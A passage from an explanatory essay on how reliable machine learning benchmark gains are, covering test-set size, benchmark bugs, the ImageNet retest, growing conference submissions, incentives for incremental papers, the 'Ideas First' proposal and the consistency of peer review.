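and calculates the probability that *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂. It starts with no preference for either network.

Suppose one network classifies 81% of 500 scans correctly and another 80%. Only the first is right on 40 scans, and only the second on 35. This is about as convincing as 40 heads in 75 coin tosses would be as evidence that the coin favors heads, and the formula gives a probability of about 28% that the second network is at least as good. With 4,000 scans and the same percentages, the probability falls to about 5%. This fits the simulations by Christodoulou and colleagues, in which establishing a lead of 0.01 took a test set at least eight times the usual 500 images, or ten times the usual size for segmentation.

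| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough data | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

Segmentation papers did better despite smaller test sets because every pixel of a scan provides information about the outline, while classifying a scan gives only a single right or wrong answer.

A paper with a 30% probability of a false claim still has a 70% chance of having named the better method, so these percentages do not mean that 86% of the classification papers were wrong. The percentages also cover only the papers that reported the necessary numbers, about half of the 347. Since papers rarely report how often two networks are right on the same images, Christodoulou and colleagues borrowed typical values from other datasets. Their conclusion held when they tried higher and lower values.

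In another respect, the estimates favor the papers, because they account only for chance in which images ended up in the test set. Lucky seeds, weak baselines and repeated use of the test set would make the claims less certain.

### When the test itself is wrong

A larger test set does not help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for speeding up programs that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The faster versions approximate some of the original program's calculations, so nobody would expect them to perform better than the original. They did perform better on some simulated tasks, which made the researchers suspicious of those results.

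Chen and colleagues audited seven robot benchmarks and, in September 2026, reported 22 bugs and four weaknesses in design. One bug affected a group of tasks in a benchmark called LIBERO-PRO. Its code took the instruction from an outdated file name, so a robot might receive the instruction to turn a stove on when the scoring program required it to be off. These are the success rates before and after the repair:

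| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original program (baseline) | 0.4% | 53.2% |
| DP-Cache, fast setting | 0.4% | 52.8% |
| DP-Cache, slow setting | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| ProbeFlow | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The baseline moved from joint last to first, but the change in rank means little. All four versions were within 0.2 points of each other before the bug fix and within 1 point after it. The bug mattered because it made programs that could do about half the tasks look almost useless.

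Another task gives stronger evidence that a fault can reverse a comparison. The robot had to move a fan that weighed 10 grams in the simulation, so even a careless grip could lift it. The fast setting of DP-Cache succeeded 61% of the time and the baseline 40%. After Chen and colleagues raised the fan's weight to a realistic 600 grams, the fast setting fell to 33% and the baseline to 38%. When they also retrained the program with the heavier fan, the fast setting rose to 45% and the baseline to 53%.

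Even switching versions of the simulation software can change a benchmark score more than most new methods do. On one task in LIBERO, a related benchmark, the same program succeeded 62% of the time with one version and 88% with another because the two versions rendered the scene differently.

Chen and colleagues began with tasks on which the faster versions looked suspiciously good. Some of those leads may have been luck, and would tend to disappear in a second trial even without a repair to the benchmark. On one set of LIBERO-PRO tasks, the fast setting was still ahead after the repair, at 22.2% against 20.0%. The audit is convincing about the bugs, which anyone can check in the code, but it can't show what share of published gains in robotics comes from them.

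### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Researchers had chosen designs by their ImageNet scores for years, so if repeated use of a test set makes a benchmark unreliable, ImageNet should have become very unreliable. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran well-known networks on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews this experiment and the work that followed.

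Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks' ranking stayed largely the same. Newer networks lost less accuracy than older ones. Overuse of the old test would probably have had the opposite effect, because the designers of newer networks could learn from more earlier results. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the fall to subtle differences between the two collections of pictures.

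Other studies have found that ImageNet rankings also hold on quite different pictures. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) tested 16 ImageNet networks on other classification datasets and found that they ranked in nearly the same order as on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) trained six well-known designs from ImageNet's history on an alternative dataset, ImageNot, and each brought an improvement similar to the one it had brought on ImageNet. A network's ImageNet rank would therefore usually have been a good guide for choosing one for another classification task, even though its exact score would have been misleading.

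This is good evidence that a benchmark can guide a field for years, and a strong reply to anyone who dismisses benchmark progress as a whole. But ImageNet has two advantages that many benchmarks lack. One is its size. With about 100 test pictures for each of 1,000 classes, the standard error of an accuracy of 76% is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 100,000) ≈ 0.14 percentage points.

With 500 pictures, it would be 1.9 points. It also helps that many of the improvements were large. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, and even a rough test will rank networks that far apart in the same order.

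The studies are weaker evidence that a half-point difference between two networks is real. About a fifth of ImageNet pictures could reasonably have more than one label. When Beyer and colleagues (2020) evaluated networks against several expert labels per picture, the gains from one network to the next shrank.

When a test is small and the competitors are close, even first place can be unstable. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2017 contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. The organizers later drew new test sets at random from the same data, and the winner for predicting school grades changed in more than half of the draws.

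### What a score can support

Psychologists have long had to decide what they may conclude about a person from a test score. The number of puzzles someone solves is a measurement, but predicting from it how well they would do a job requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this reasoning, called validity theory, to benchmarks. In their notation,

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*,

where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is the set of additional assumptions, and *I* is the conclusion. Broader conclusions need more assumptions, and evidence against one of them weakens the conclusion even if the score is correct.

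A paper may use a score to support a claim about the test, about the task, or about why the method works.

| Claim | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| About this test | Network A would beat network B on new pictures of the same kind. | Nobody used the test pictures for training or tuning. They are a random sample, and there are enough of them. |
| About the task | Network A is better at recognizing objects. | A also wins on other relevant datasets. The classes, pictures and scoring method represent the task well. |
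| About the cause | Network A wins because of its new module. | The two networks differ only in the module, and a test of the proposed explanation succeeds. |

Claims about performance on the test itself are the easiest to support, but many of the medical papers don't support even these, because their test sets are too small for the leads they report. The problem in WHU-CD was leakage, since the networks had already trained on most of the squares in the test set.

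Claims about the task also depend on the scoring method. The ImageNet contest counted a network as right if the correct label was among the five it produced. Under this rule, as Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, a network can get full marks for labelling a miniature schnauzer as a miniature schnauzer, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. Another network could produce five sensible labels for a dog on a street and get no marks because the official label is missing. Colorization has a similar weakness, since its usual metrics only partly match people's judgments.

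Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that a sound benchmark can show that one design makes fewer errors than another. The inferences they list don't include a separate one about why it does. A score alone can't establish the reason, so a paper can report a good score and still explain it wrongly. Testing the explanation takes an experiment that checks what it predicts.

### Evidence for a small gain

A lead of half a point has to be measured much more carefully than a lead of 10 points, which can hold up even when the evaluation was quite careless. Each common source of false gains needs its own check.

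| Doubt | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The baseline was weak. | The researchers train the baseline themselves, with equally good pretrained parts and as many tuning attempts as their own method. |
| Better training caused the gain. | The baseline also gets the new training recipe. |
| The runs were lucky. | Both methods have several runs, and the paper reports the average and the spread. |
| The test pictures were lucky. | The paper gives a margin of error for the difference between the methods, based on the same pictures. |
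| The researchers tuned on the test set. | They make every choice on a validation set and use the test set only at the end. |
| The benchmark is faulty. | They look for duplicates and inspect examples that only one method gets right. The gain appears on a second dataset. |

The number of runs needed depends on how much the scores vary. If each method has *n* runs and the standard deviation between runs is *s*, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is *s*√(2/*n*). With *s* = 0.3, the standard error is 0.42 points for single runs, almost as large as a half-point gain. With five runs of each method it falls to 0.19, and the same gain becomes fairly convincing. The U-Net on WHU-CD had a standard deviation of 1.32. If a competing method varied as much, each would need more than 50 runs for a half-point gain to be twice the standard error. On such a benchmark, it makes more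 sense to look for a larger effect or build a better test.

These requirements take time and money. Woods reports Irpan's argument that proof of reproducibility is too expensive to demand from every paper, and proposes that the field share the work. Conferences could reward researchers who test existing methods on new data, and companies with plenty of data could do some of the testing. This is reasonable for large models that few groups can afford to train even once, but it does not justify strong claims based on weak evidence. A group that can afford only one run can still publish the result as preliminary.

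Some checks take very little work. Researchers can release their network's answer for every test picture along with the total score. Another group could then count the pictures that only one of the two methods gets right and calculate how likely the lead is to be luck, without training a network.

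## Why are there so many incremental papers, and what are they worth?

A research group may need months to confirm a half-point gain if it tunes its baseline, repeats every run and tests on a second dataset. It can write several papers in that time if it skips these checks. Nobody separately counts incremental papers, those that advance only slightly on earlier work, but the total number of papers has grown so fast that conferences and preprint servers have begun to limit submissions.

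### Submission counts and caps

CVPR received 13,008 submissions in 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received over 24,000 for its 2026 meeting (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*) and accepted 6,352, or about 26% (陈, 2026, *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*). The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000, about twice as many as the year before. These came from 75,000 different authors (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

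Counts from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) show the longer trend. ICLR (2026) published the counts for 2025 and 2026. The 2017 and 2018 counts come from Paper Copilot's unofficial tally, *iclr statistics*, and the 2013 count comes from a table that Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media.

| Conference year | Submissions |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 67 |
| 2017 | 490 |
| 2018 | 1,013 |
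| 2025 | 11,603 |
| 2026 | 19,525 |
| 2027 | about 60,000 (unofficial) |

The figure for 2027 is the least certain. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026), a *China Science Daily* article, reports that submission numbers on the conference's website passed 60,000 after the abstract deadline. The number of finished papers may be lower, since some people register an abstract and never upload a paper. The table Hiemstra shared ends with 55,972 for 2026, but that is probably the running total since 2013, because ICLR's own count for 2026 is 19,525. Submissions seem to have roughly tripled from 2026 to 2027.

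Adding up the conferences' totals would count some papers more than once, because authors often resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. If every submission had a 27% chance of acceptance and authors never gave up, they would submit each paper about 3.7 times on average (1/0.27).

ArXiv, which covers physics and mathematics as well as computer science, has also grown much faster recently. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two.

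On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap to give arXiv time to improve its moderation. Before AI tools, nobody could produce independent papers beyond a certain rate, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few people who submitted well above it. AI tools have removed that constraint. The September submissions alone generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

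Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, even though a researcher with AI tools may get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count toward the submission limit. However, the limit is easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits. Large collaborations can have different co-authors submit their papers, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

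For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, of which only one may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. The limit of 20 will hardly reduce the total number of papers, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. ICLR's organizers set it that high partly to protect junior researchers, who can't always control how many papers their lab head signs. They also acknowledge that the one-paper rule gives experienced researchers a reason to add their names to papers they didn't work on.

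### More authors, or more papers from each?

Submissions can grow because more people write papers or because the same people write more of them:

papers = authors × papers per author / authors per paper.

If the average AAAI paper had five authors, the 75,000 authors would have averaged about 1.9 papers each. Estimating how much each of the two causes contributed to the growth would require the same figures for the year before.

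Newcomers probably account for most of the earlier growth. ICLR submissions rose by about 42% a year from 2018 to 2025, and the organizers say much of the field's growth came before AI tools could contribute much to research. They describe a field with many more newcomers than experts. Between 2025 and 2026, submissions rose by 68% but reviewers by only 18%. In China, according to figures quoted by 侯, universities planned to admit 435,000 computing students in 2024, an increase of more than 40,000.

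The latest jump is harder to explain by newcomers alone, because universities can't train three times as many researchers in a year. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author across open repositories, though without a figure. But AI tools also let people who couldn't have written a paper before write one, so new authors may still account for part of the jump.

### Why small changes pay

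Chinese universities admit some graduate students on recommendation, without the national entrance examination. 侯 describes how one successful applicant, Cheng Zhenfei, prepared. In his second year, when he had no clear research interest, Cheng looked for a supervisor whose students had published at leading conferences, and told the supervisor that he wanted a first-author paper for his application. After submitting his papers, he sent more than 300 emails to possible supervisors, then worked online for six research groups over the same few months.

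His plan made sense given the deadlines. Huang Yating, who studies education at Zhejiang University, points out that a full cycle of reading, experiments, writing and review often takes most of a year or longer, while students need something to show before the summer of their third year.

Suppose a student has 12 months. A small change to an existing network takes two months and has a 30% chance of becoming a paper. An ambitious project takes the whole year and has a 25% chance. Six small projects produce 1.8 papers on average, and the chance of at least one is

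1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

If an ambitious success is worth 20 times as much to other researchers as a small one, the ambitious project has an expected value of 0.25 × 20 = 5, compared with 1.8 for the six small ones. But anyone who needs a paper by the deadline should still choose the small projects. A student whose ambitious project fails may have learned more, but has no paper to show a committee.

Shared benchmarks are one reason small projects can be so short. A student can download the data, the code for a strong baseline and its published score, then change one part of a system that already works. If the change does not help, the student can undo it and try another. Someone who starts on a new problem has to collect the pictures, build the first baseline and persuade reviewers that the problem matters.

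Companies also have incentives to pursue high benchmark scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

When more applicants have papers, each paper does less to set an applicant apart, so applicants try to write more. Rumors make this worse. Students told Han Xiaoguang, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, that a doctoral place in Hong Kong now requires three papers at top conferences. Xue Tianfan, a professor in Hong Kong, once aimed for the same number because of a rumor about an American university, and later realized that his supervisor had never required it. Applicants can see how many papers successful candidates had, but not why supervisors chose them.

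On October 16, 2026, Han and more than 100 colleagues published an appeal for "slow research", asking university teachers not to select graduate students by their number of papers. Many students were understandably angry, because some of the signatories published a great deal themselves or had turned those students down. A student who slows down alone falls behind those who don't, so the people who select students have to change first.

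Han interviewed an applicant, a third-year student, who was first author of a paper submitted to ICLR but could not clearly explain what problem it addressed or what was new. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the applicant had run the experiments in two months. Such a project can still be good training if the student takes part in all of it. Xiu Liangyu, another signatory, wants applicants to go through a complete research cycle but considers publication secondary. Much of an incremental project's value to a beginner therefore doesn't depend on publishing it.

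Publishing a paper also takes reviewers' time. If each paper gets three reviews and each review takes five hours, the middle of the range CVPR suggests, 60,000 papers would take 900,000 hours to review, or about 450 years of full-time work. A small result can easily be worth 15 hours of experts' time if a few groups build on it, but many papers aren't used that way.

### The case against a benchmark monoculture

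Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the history of this pattern in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They argue that until the late 1980s, AI researchers worked like basic scientists, choosing their own problems and judging progress through peer review and theoretical agreement. Funding shrank after disappointing results. American government sponsors then steered the field toward tasks of military and commercial interest and asked for measurable progress, meaning better predictions on shared datasets.

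The new system made it clear what counted as success and helped the field absorb new people quickly. According to Koch and Peterson, it also made research conservative, because a method that starts out worse on the standard measure attracts few people to improve it, even if it might be easier to explain or need less energy. They use the term "epistemic monoculture" for a field in which nearly everyone pursues knowledge in the same way, which here came to mean building ever larger neural networks. Diaz-Rodriguez uses the term to argue that benchmarking favors particular tasks and pushes other goals aside.

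In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied which datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. They found that researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on a few datasets, although the trend was weaker in language processing. More than half of all uses involved datasets from 12 institutions.

A new benchmark can't reduce concentration until people use it, so counting new benchmarks gives a different impression from measuring their use. Eriksson and colleagues report that about 46% of the AI safety benchmarks in one survey appeared in 2023 alone. They also found that many papers proposing benchmarks leave the usual assumptions about benchmarking unquestioned, so a field could have hundreds of tests and still judge all its work in the same way.

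### Normal science and shared tests

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", using a shared framework to solve puzzles such as measuring a quantity more precisely or extending a theory to a new case. Though it looks modest, this work makes expectations precise enough for scientists to notice when something doesn't fit. On this view, a large number of small papers is a sign of a mature field.

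Kuhn's puzzle-solvers, however, have a theory that predicts roughly what they should find. An astronomer who calculates where a planet should be and finds it somewhere else knows that something is wrong. A group that expects only a higher score learns less from failure. If the score falls, the group usually drops the change without publishing. An incremental paper is most like normal science when the researchers predict which pictures should improve and then check. Diaz-Rodriguez also cites Kuhn in support of small steps, so the disagreement is over whether a higher score alone is a step.

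Two defenders of benchmarks rely less on theory. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho attributes rapid progress to the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. Together, these let researchers rerun someone else's work with almost no effort, improve it and pass it on. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that a benchmark can serve its purpose even if its exact scores don't carry over to new data, as long as the ranking of methods does.

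The gains can add up considerably. If each of 20 papers removes 3% of the remaining errors, the share left is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54,

so the 20 papers together nearly halve the error rate. If only ten of the improvements are real, 74% of the errors remain. The next group also has to find out which ten to keep, and that can take more work than producing any one of them did.

The concentration of research on a few datasets doesn't settle the dispute between critics and defenders, because researchers need shared datasets to compare methods. Whether gains hold up when retested matters more. The defenders' account predicts that they usually will, and the ranking of networks on ImageNet did largely hold on new images. But most of the claimed progress in metric learning did not hold up in a fair comparison, probably in part because researchers had kept copying low scores for old loss functions, even though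 shared data and code would have let them rerun those functions.

If the critics are right, researchers will also neglect problems that their benchmarks leave out. For years, the usual colorization tests left out the way old film darkens reds, although a 2021 project on restoring portraits had already accounted for it. But once Maheshwari and colleagues had diagnosed the problem, shared testing made it easy to compare fixes.

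AlexNet's success in the 2012 ImageNet contest fits both accounts. Many vision researchers had doubted its approach, but its result on a common test won them over quickly, and the field then converged on that approach. Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarking brought remarkable achievements, and they see its success as a challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration to advance. Their objection is about what the field stopped exploring, which can't be seen from rising scores.

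### Ideas First

Diaz-Rodriguez's 2026 proposal, called "Ideas First", would keep benchmarks but stop using them as the main measure of a contribution. The sequence is

idea → signature → tailored experiment.

An idea is a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, including where the claim should hold and where it may fail. It often comes from a simplified case that researchers can analyze. A signature is a pattern that should appear in a full-size model if the idea is right. Researchers then design an experiment to look for the pattern, varying the factors that, according to the idea, should strengthen or weaken it. They also include a negative control, a case in which the pattern should not appear.

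For illustration, Diaz-Rodriguez invents a study of "topic inertia". Theory for a single layer of attention suggests that a language model stays closer to the topic of its prompt as the prompt gets longer. To test this, the imaginary researchers take prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) from 200 private documents and measure how similar each model's continuation is to its prompt. Similarity should rise with prompt length in models that use attention, but not in an older kind of network without it.

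The control in this example is weaker than it looks. A longer prompt gives any competent model more information about the topic, so similarity could rise for that reason alone. The older network might show no rise only because it writes badly. A better control would be a network without attention that writes about as well as the others.

Diaz-Rodriguez expects a conventional reviewer to ask why the study stops at 200 tokens, uses old models and does not improve a benchmark score. These demands favor large laboratories, and Diaz-Rodriguez argues that they add little if a small experiment already shows the pattern clearly. Reviewers should instead ask whether the evidence could have contradicted the idea. By this standard, a group with one graphics card could make a full contribution.

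### A colorization paper under this scheme

In diffusion colorizers such as Palette, a car that has started to turn red tends to stay red in later steps. Suppose a group hypothesizes that the colorizer fixes an object's color in the first fifth of its steps and uses the rest for shading and edges.

To find out, the researchers stop the colorizer partway, save the unfinished picture, and complete it ten times with different random noise. They then calculate how often two completed versions give the object the same color:

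agreement = Σ *p*²,

where *p* is the share of versions with a particular color and the sum runs over all colors. If a car comes out red, blue, green and white equally often, the agreement is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If every version is red, it is 1.

| Part of the scheme | In this paper |
|---|---|
| Idea | The colorizer settles an object's color early. |
| Scope | Objects that could have several colors, in colorizers that add fresh noise as they go |
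| Signature | Agreement about cars rises from about 0.25 to above 0.9 within the first fifth of the steps. |
| Negative control | Agreement about grass is high from the start and hardly changes. |
| Result that would refute the idea | Versions saved at the halfway point still disagree about the cars. |

The researchers have to predict when agreement will rise. A rise alone would prove nothing, because versions that share all but the last step will look alike whatever the mechanism is. The researchers should also fix the 0.9 figure before they see any results. With 200 photographs, five saving points and ten versions from each, they need 10,000 pictures. At five seconds per picture, that takes about 14 hours on one graphics card, with no training.

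Designers could use this paper's result, although it would not improve FID and a reviewer looking for a better score would find no contribution. If color is settled early, a tool that lets people choose a car's color needs to intervene only in the early steps and can leave the shading alone. If the prediction fails, designers will know they have to control the later steps as well. The group should repeat the test on a second colorizer, since one program might behave unusually.

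### The objection from scaling and engineering

The most serious objection to Ideas First is that much recent progress came from scaling and engineering, often before anyone could explain it. Diaz-Rodriguez's own examples of benchmark-driven work include CLIP, which connects pictures with text, and the language model GPT-3. In colorization, the plain squared-error baseline in the Palette study did better than earlier systems designed specifically for color. If reviewers had always demanded a mechanism, they might have delayed some of the most useful systems.

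Diaz-Rodriguez replies that even fields dominated by engineering need to understand mechanisms for progress to last. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It offers three well-known successes, chosen in hindsight, as examples of idea-centered work, and doesn't compare groups that follow the scheme with groups that don't. One of the three, the neural tangent kernel, explains how very wide networks behave early in training. It is a clear case of a confirmed prediction, but its effect on practical systems is much harder to show than ResNet's.

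The line between scaling and ideas is also less sharp than the objection assumes. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model that Diaz-Rodriguez lists as benchmark-driven, was built to test an idea. Its designers had concluded from many smaller training runs that the largest models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. The predicted signature was that a smaller model trained on more text would do better with the same amount of computation. They trained one, in a very expensive experiment, and it did.

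Another objection is that researchers can adjust a tailored experiment, perhaps unconsciously, until it confirms their favorite explanation, whereas a public benchmark is harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that negative controls and explicit predictions can make targeted tests just as rigorous. That holds if the researchers commit to the prediction beforehand, as the colorization group would with its figure of 0.9. The scheme is therefore a good standard for papers that claim to explain something, but a paper that makes a useful system ten times cheaper can contribute without it.

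### When AI agents write the papers

An AI agent can change a network's settings, start the training, read the score and try again without a person watching. This suits incremental research on benchmarks, in which each attempt is short and a program can judge the result. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes, none of which does anything, and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the 1,000 will lie about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, a gain of

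3.24 × 0.3 ≈ 0.97 points.

An agent can make 1,000 attempts, which a student working by hand might never have finished, and then write a fluent explanation of why the winning change works. If someone asked for repeated runs on new test images, they would show that the gain was luck.

ICLR's organizers wrote in September 2026 that AI systems can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who don't know the related work and can't check the main claims. They find that the systems have poor taste in research questions, even when the results are correct. They also say that competition for jobs pushes established researchers as well as newcomers to use these tools to produce more papers than reviewers can handle.

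It is hard to measure how much of the growth is due to AI. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while arXiv as a whole doubled. AI tools may have contributed, but the field also attracted more people during those years. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis of ICLR 2026 in which 9% of submitted papers had text that was more than half AI-written. This doesn't show who did the research, since a careful scientist may have had AI polish the English, and another author may have written up an AI agent's experiments by hand.

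ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions, or roughly 3,900 papers, had no author on the final list of reviewers. The organizers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among the authors. If nearly all the other submissions went to full review, these rates imply that the conference accepted around 460 papers from the group. The organizers say that many papers in the group clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated material and many others were excellent, so a ban on such authors would have removed excellent papers along with the poor ones.

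Cheap papers also tell committees less about the people who wrote them. Suppose half of a university's applicants are strong. Without AI, 60% of the strong applicants and 15% of the weak ones manage to publish, so an applicant with a paper is strong with a probability of

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 80%.

If AI raises the two shares to 90% and 60%, the probability falls to 0.90 / 1.50, or 60%, hardly better than the 50% the committee started from. Xue Tianfan made the same point to 侯, saying that a few papers of any quality used to show that a student had reached a certain level, but that with AI a person can publish without really understanding the field.

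Han says he has turned down applicants with three or four papers, and that he looks at what the papers contain instead of how many there are. Of two students who joined his group, he says the one without publications did well and the one with several was unremarkable. Two students are too few to support a general conclusion, but any department could run a larger test by comparing how many papers its graduate students had when they applied with how they turned out.

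## Can reviewers tell what is novel?

A professor who reads an applicant's papers instead of counting them has to judge how much of each one is new. Conference reviewers make the same judgment about every submission. Their instructions are more favorable to modest papers than many rejected researchers might expect.

CVPR told its reviewers in 2025, and again for 2026, that failing to beat the best score on a benchmark is not by itself grounds for rejection. A reviewer who writes that something "has been done before" must name the earlier work and explain how closely it relates. Reviewers also should not reject a paper only because a preprint with a similar idea has appeared. This rule protects groups that reach the same idea independently, as two colorization groups did in 2016.

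In its training material, CVPR warns reviewers against the "novelty fallacy" of accepting a paper because it is novel or rejecting it because "it's just a small tweak". It gives sample verdicts on two modest papers. The first gets a weak accept because it explains a trade-off between speed and accuracy, although it doesn't beat every competitor. The second gets a weak reject because its network closely resembles an earlier one and its new training procedure looks like an implementation detail. This distinction is reasonable but can be hard to apply, because a training procedure can matter about as much as the network's design, as it did for ConvNeXt.

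### Five contribution types at NeurIPS

The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines list a novel combination of existing techniques as a form of originality if the paper explains the reasoning behind it well. They also state that a paper can be original without a new method, for example by evaluating existing methods in a way that provides new insight.

NeurIPS (2026) also requires authors to choose one of five contribution types, which they can't change after submission. The choice affects how reviewers apply the usual criteria. NeurIPS introduced the types to encourage a wider variety of papers and illustrated them with well-known work.

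| Type | What reviewers look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Well-supported claims that advance methods or understanding | Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in pictures |
| Theory | Correct proofs under appropriate assumptions; experiments are optional | The neural tangent kernel |
| Use-Inspired | A design that fits an existing need outside the field | Estimating the height of forest canopies |
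| Concept & Feasibility | A highly original idea with more potential than one paper can test | Capsule networks, a new kind of network tried mainly on simple images |
| Negative Results | A surprising failure or limit, with an analysis of it | Evidence that the usual explanations of why neural networks work on new data were inadequate |

The last two types must meet a higher standard of originality. Suppose a group finds that two popular colorization modules cancel each other out. To qualify as a negative result, the finding must contradict something researchers widely believe, and the group must support it with more than a disappointing score. A paper that only reports that the combination failed would probably not be accepted.

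The choice between the General and Use-Inspired types can change what evidence a paper needs, as it would for Maheshwari and colleagues' paper on colorizing old films.

| Question | General | Use-Inspired |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the problem matter? | Copying the lightness of the input limits most colorizers. | Archives or historians already want better color in such photographs. |
| What is original? | The diagnosis, and a reasoned combination of an image editor with simulated film | The way known parts fit the properties of old film |
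| Which pictures should it use? | Large standard datasets, in ordinary gray and simulated old film | Genuine old photographs, some with documented colors |
| Which methods should it compare? | Current colorizers, including one retrained on the same simulated film | Those colorizers, and whatever archives use now, such as coloring by hand |
| What should the tests explain? | Whether the ability to change lightness causes the improvement | Which choices help on real film, and why |

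The paper is currently closer to General than to Use-Inspired, because its scores come from standard photographs rather than genuine old plates. But a reviewer of a Use-Inspired paper would have little reason to mind that DDColor does better on ordinary gray photographs, since the archive doesn't need to color those.

NeurIPS's canopy example is encouraging for applied work of this kind. Its core models were not new, but the researchers analyzed what made their data unusual and designed a loss function to suit it. Zhang and colleagues did much the same for image colorization in 2016.

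### Two committees for the same papers

Whether reviewers can apply such rules consistently is a separate question. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence tested the consistency of decisions when they ran the NeurIPS program in 2014. They chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, which worked independently. Authors wrote a separate reply to each committee. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give these results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

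| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees split on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half. If the committees had accepted the same numbers of papers, 43 and 44, at random, they would have agreed on about 43 × 44 / 166 ≈ 11 acceptances and split on about 64 papers. They did much better than chance, but the outcome for an author near the threshold still depended heavily on luck.

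In 2021 the conference was about five times larger, and the organizers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them. The second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first accepted. These two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. If both had chosen that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years the committees disagreed about two thirds as often as they would have by chance, so growth had not made decisions noticeably more arbitrary.

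The larger experiment also suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. This makes sense if reviewers can recognize weak papers but have trouble ranking good ones, because a stricter threshold falls among the good ones.

*The Review Lottery* (2026) tries to estimate this kind of noise from ordinary ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025, without a second committee. With three reviewers per paper, its simulated rate of split decisions for 2021 matches the rate that NeurIPS measured. If the method holds up, conferences could track their consistency every year.

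Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They modeled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *f* is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, *b* is the reviewer's general strictness or generosity, and *ε* is the reviewer's personal view of this paper. The variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *ε*. Once they had corrected for strictness, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion.

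This model may even be too optimistic. Averaging three independent reviewers should cancel much of the personal part, so that two committees' average scores would have a correlation of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75.

The measured correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and adjust their scores, which makes them agree more with each other than with reviewers outside it.

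More agreement among reviewers isn't always better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If reviewers share a prejudice against simple combinations of known components, some disagreement at least gives such papers a chance.

### Agreement about novelty

The split decisions don't show whether the committees disagreed about novelty or about something else, such as the experiments. The 2014 data are more specific because reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about each paper. They could judge it different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact or, even if it was correct and well executed, "incremental and unlikely to have much impact".

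The two committees agreed less on the incremental-or-different question (a correlation of 0.27) than on overall quality (0.55). Part of the gap may come from the format, since a yes-or-no answer contains less information than a score from 1 to 10. The question also combines novelty with predicted impact, so it doesn't measure novelty alone.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. They used the logarithm of the citation count, so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result.

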